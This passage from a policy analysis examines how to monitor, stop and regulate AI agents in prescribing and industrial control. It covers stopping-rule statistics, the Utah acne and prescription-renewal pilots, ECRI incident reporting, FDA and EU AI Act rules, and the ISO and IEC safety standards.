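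A change in the mix of cases can raise an agent's error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it makes an error for 0.1% of ordinary patients and 2% of those with failing kidneys. If patients with failing kidneys go from 5% to 20% of the total, the overall error rate rises from about 0.2% to 0.48%.

### When to stop, and what happens next

Staff should set stopping rules before the agent starts work, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose tests showed that a separate dose check blocks one in 1,000 of the agent's orders. A ward that gives 200 doses a day would then expect about six blocked orders in 30 days. If the rule is to stop the agent after 12 blocked orders in that period, an agent whose error rate had not changed would be stopped by chance in about one month in 50. An agent whose error rate had tripled would be stopped in about 19 months in 20.

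A month is too long to wait to detect a broken calculator, which could spoil 6,000 doses in that time. Running a few cases with known answers through every tool each morning would catch many such faults before the first patient is treated. Severe errors also need a stricter rule. In the outline safety case for the children's ward, the claim was that fewer than one dose in 100,000 would reach a child at more than twice the intended amount. The ward gives 73,000 doses a year, so one such overdose would not disprove the claim, but the ward should still stop using the agent for that drug until someone has found the cause. If the claim were true, the chance of two such overdoses in the same month would be less than one in 500.

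Switching off an agent is safe only if staff can take over its work. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per order, 200 orders a day take ten hours. A hospital that has cut those hours from its staffing cannot simply return to manual work. Staff also need a list of unfinished tasks, especially commands that a pump has received but not confirmed, or they may give a dose twice. Regular practice would show whether the handover works.

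Any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools requires new tests, as described earlier. The hospital can also run the new version on live orders without letting it act, and compare its proposals with those of the old version. The hospital should then return to closer human review for a while, because the new version may fail on different patients than the old one did.

### The acne pilot in Utah

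Utah uses a staged scheme of this kind. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its Nolla Derm app issues new acne prescriptions to adults in the state without an office visit. Patients answer questions and scan their face, and the software selects a treatment. The software is publicly described as AI, and although it is unclear whether it is a language-model agent, the same stages could apply to one.

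The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the state's licensing division joined. It relaxes specified state rules for 12 months and explicitly does not endorse the technology. The company must follow the safeguards in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company must also have a plan for monitoring risks, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

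The pilot has three stages:

1. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews only a sample.

Accounts of the review process differ. According to the company's post, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, second-stage reviews take place at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. A weekly sample would reveal a sudden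 fault sooner than a monthly one of the same total size.

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

### What a clean record would show

If physicians find no serious prescribing errors in 100 patients, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. For 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

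The strength of the evidence from the third stage depends on how many people use the app. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100 of them. A month with no errors found would put the error rate below 3%, no better than the first stage, and nine such months would put it below about 0.33%. The sample is good at detecting common faults. If the software began to make errors in 5% of cases, the first month's sample would almost certainly include one. But if it made one serious error in 1,000 cases, it would make about nine over the nine months, and the samples would have a 39% chance of missing them all. The company has promised to review every side effect, but it can review only those that patients report.

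Meeting the agreement target is also weak evidence, because the target allows up to five disagreements in 100 cases. If physicians disagreed with the software 10% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing. At a 7% disagreement rate, the chance would be 29%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. That rate would meet the target, but it doesn't measure how serious the remaining disagreements are.

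The absence of serious adverse events is even less informative, because acne creams rarely cause any. If one patient in 10,000 normally has a serious reaction and the software doubled that rate, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 500 patients.

The pilot's safety therefore rests mainly on the choice of drugs. The software can choose only among pre-approved treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. Because the software picks from a list, it has little opportunity to make a tenfold dosing error. It could still mistake another skin disease for acne, or prescribe a cream that a patient is allergic to or should avoid during pregnancy.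 An error rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for these treatments, but it would be far too high for injected opioids.

### Early results from prescription renewals

A related pilot has run for longer and involves riskier drugs. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

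Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In about six or seven of every 100 cases, then, the system recommended a renewal that the physician would not have made in the same way. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

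The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Physicians were still approving every request, so the lack of incidents shows that the software was safe with physician approval over that period, but does not show that it would be safe without it.

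*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, also reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This complicates any fixed target for agreement, because if two good physicians agree on only 91% of requests, even a perfect system will score about 91%. Nolla's first stage could help, because having two physicians judge the same case independently also shows how often physicians disagree.

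The state has also made changes in response to early findings, including removing one drug from Doctronic's list. Monitoring is meant to lead to such corrections, but the state had reviewed and approved the original list with that drug on it.

### Reporting AI errors to ECRI

A hospital cannot tell from its own log whether other hospitals have had the same problem. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network in 2026 to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI in patient care. ECRI investigates the reports and tells the senders what it finds. Its separate programme for safety events of all kinds has gathered more than 8 million reports.

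AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* gives the first figures, which come from a survey of 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance rather than from the new reports. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. These are percentages of leaders, so they don't measure how often AI outputs are wrong. A leader at a large hospital who heard of one error among a million outputs would count the same as one who saw an error every week.

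Incident reports cannot give an error rate either, because nobody reports how many times the tool worked. They can reveal a new kind of fault, such as a calculator that confuses two steroids, and a few detailed reports may be enough to warn every hospital that uses it. But many errors go unreported. According to TechTarget, ECRI believes that complicated reporting systems and fear of blame keep staff from reporting harm. ECRI's list of safety concerns for 2026 ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first and poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth.

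Incident reports are especially likely to omit silent failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 plausible ones. Staff notice 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the plausible ones, and report a fifth of what they notice. The reports would contain 18 obvious errors and 2 plausible ones, and a reader could wrongly conclude that plausible errors are rare. If the number of reports doubles the next year, the cause could be more errors, more use of the agent or a better reporting form.

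Incident reports may not establish what caused a failure. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes TruDi, a surgical navigation device. Reports of wrong positions and injured patients followed the addition of AI-supported functions, but did not identify the AI as the cause. An investigator would need a log of inputs, versions and outputs to determine the cause in such a case.

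### US rules on medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Federal law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines. It must support a health professional, not a patient, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

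An agent that shows a pharmacist the kidney patient's weight, his creatinine, the lines they came from and the formula could meet all four conditions for exemption. FDA guidance had treated software that gives one specific recommendation as a device, but a revision in January 2026 relaxed this when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not require evidence of how often an exempt agent misreads a weight or how often pharmacists notice. The exemption would not cover an agent that programs an infusion pump, because it acts instead of advising.

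Nolla Derm analyses pictures of faces and serves patients, so it appears to fail two of the conditions. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the app is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot, and whether software may prescribe at all.

Makers of most higher-risk medical devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale, and must then report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices describe how the model performs in different groups of patients and how they will monitor it in use. These requirements and recommendations suit a device with one defined function, but an agent that can write a new calculator for each task has no fixed set of functions for the FDA to review.

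A significant change to a device normally needs a new review. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can instead approve a plan for future changes in advance. In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe each change, the tests the new version must pass and the risks the change brings. The maker of a dosing agent could use such a plan to add a drug to its calculator. Planning for an outside supplier to replace the language model would be much harder, because the maker cannot describe a model that does not exist yet. The practical solution is a contract with the supplier that keeps the model version fixed.

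### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most medical software that influences treatment is in this group. Annex III of the Act also lists safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water as high-risk.

The Act requires the maker of a high-risk agent to manage its risks throughout its life, declare its accuracy, build in automatic event logging and monitor it after sale. People who oversee the agent must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. A hospital that uses the agent must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, since a calculator bug can remain hidden for longer.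 The Act sets no maximum error rate. A tool-call log that leaves out units could probably still count as a record of events.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to medical-device agents in December 2026, but the EU's medical-device law already requires makers to assess risks and report serious incidents.

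An agent can also enter the high-risk group after its release. If a hospital gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose, such as setting pump rates, the hospital takes on the maker's duties. It would then need technical documents about the model that only the supplier has.

### Safety standards for devices and plants

Device makers usually meet their risk-management duties by following the standard ISO 14971. As Gangopadhyay and colleagues summarise, a maker must identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify measures to control them, judge the risk that remains, and draw on information from production and use. A companion standard, IEC 62304, covers the development and maintenance of medical software. After a software change or a complaint, the maker must work out which parts of the safety analysis it affects.

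Applying ISO 14971 to a dosing agent means listing misread weights and faulty calculators as causes of an overdose, and showing that measures such as the source link work. The maker decides how much risk is acceptable, so two firms can follow the standard and accept very different error rates. IEC 62304 suits the harness and the calculators but fits the language model poorly, because nobody can trace a misreading to a line of code that violated a requirement.

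IEC 61508 is the basic industrial standard for electronic safety systems and defines the SIL grades mentioned earlier. It requires engineers to specify each safety function, develop it by methods suited to its grade and assess changes before making them. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A language model used as a shutdown system would have great difficulty meeting the standard, so engineers should keep the agent out of that function.

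An agent that only changes setpoints is part of the ordinary control system. Unless that system is developed as a safety system, the standard does not allow a designer to assume that it will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. That figure is an assumption about conventional controllers, and an agent could easily fail dangerously more often. A plant that adds an agent should therefore count how often the shutdown system has to act.

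ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses AI in safety systems. It classifies AI by how directly its use affects a safety function and by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology. An agent that changes a reactor's temperature is outside the shutdown system but can affect how often the plant needs that system. The report gives only guidance, but a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add binding requirements.

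The table applies these rules to agents from earlier examples.

| Agent | FDA | EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Main safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a kidney dose to a pharmacist and shows its sources | Possibly exempt | Probably high-risk | ISO 14971 if it is a device |
| Programs an infusion pump | Device | High-risk | ISO 14971 |
| Changes setpoints in a chemical plant | Not covered | High-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product | IEC 61508 for the separate shutdown system |
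| Operates protection equipment in a power grid | Not covered | High-risk | IEC 61508 or a standard based on it |
| Designs a steel beam | Not covered | Usually not high-risk | None for the agent; design codes for the beam |

The beam agent has the least oversight of the five, although a collapsed floor could kill more people than one wrong dose. The law relies on the engineer who signs the design.

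### Staged use or proof first?

Utah's dispute over Doctronic was about whether a state may gather safety evidence from real patients. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that the state had not consulted the board, and argued that every prescription renewal needs clinical judgement because a patient's side effects, other medicines or best dose may have changed. In Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist gave the example of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but the system cannot.

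State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued that the pilot was already as safe as ordinary care because a physician reviewed every decision. They also cited outside medical reviewers, monthly reports, automatic referral of complicated cases and their own power to change or cancel the pilot. More broadly, they argued that a limited trial gives lawmakers evidence they would not otherwise have.

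Firms add that waiting also has drawbacks. Nolla's chief executive argues that AI can help people who would otherwise go without care. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic's Pavelle says AI could soon also treat strep throat and recurrent urinary infections by protocol. Proponents quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) want to update the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals.

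Some critics, including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts cited by Sunil, accept AI prescribing in principle but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take examinations before they get a licence. The options for permanent rules in Utah's slides include a similar process, with FDA-evaluated training followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. Another option is to require evidence from monitored clinical trials.

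The officials' argument is convincing for the first stage but much weaker after that. Physicians' approval protects the early patients, but if the 1,250 cases cover all 192 drugs, they average only six or seven per drug, so a fault specific to one drug could easily go unseen. A serious error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have a 29% chance of not appearing in the 1,250. The small sample is less worrying for acne creams, where an error would usually do little harm.

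Proof in advance is also more feasible than the dispute suggests. Doctronic could continue its first stage until physicians had approved 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error. That would support a serious-error rate below one in 1,000 before any patient depended on the software alone. At two minutes per renewal, the reviews would take physicians about 100 hours. They would still cover only about 16 renewals per drug, so the state could let the software renew drugs without a physician one group at a time, starting with those where a wrong renewal would do the least harm.
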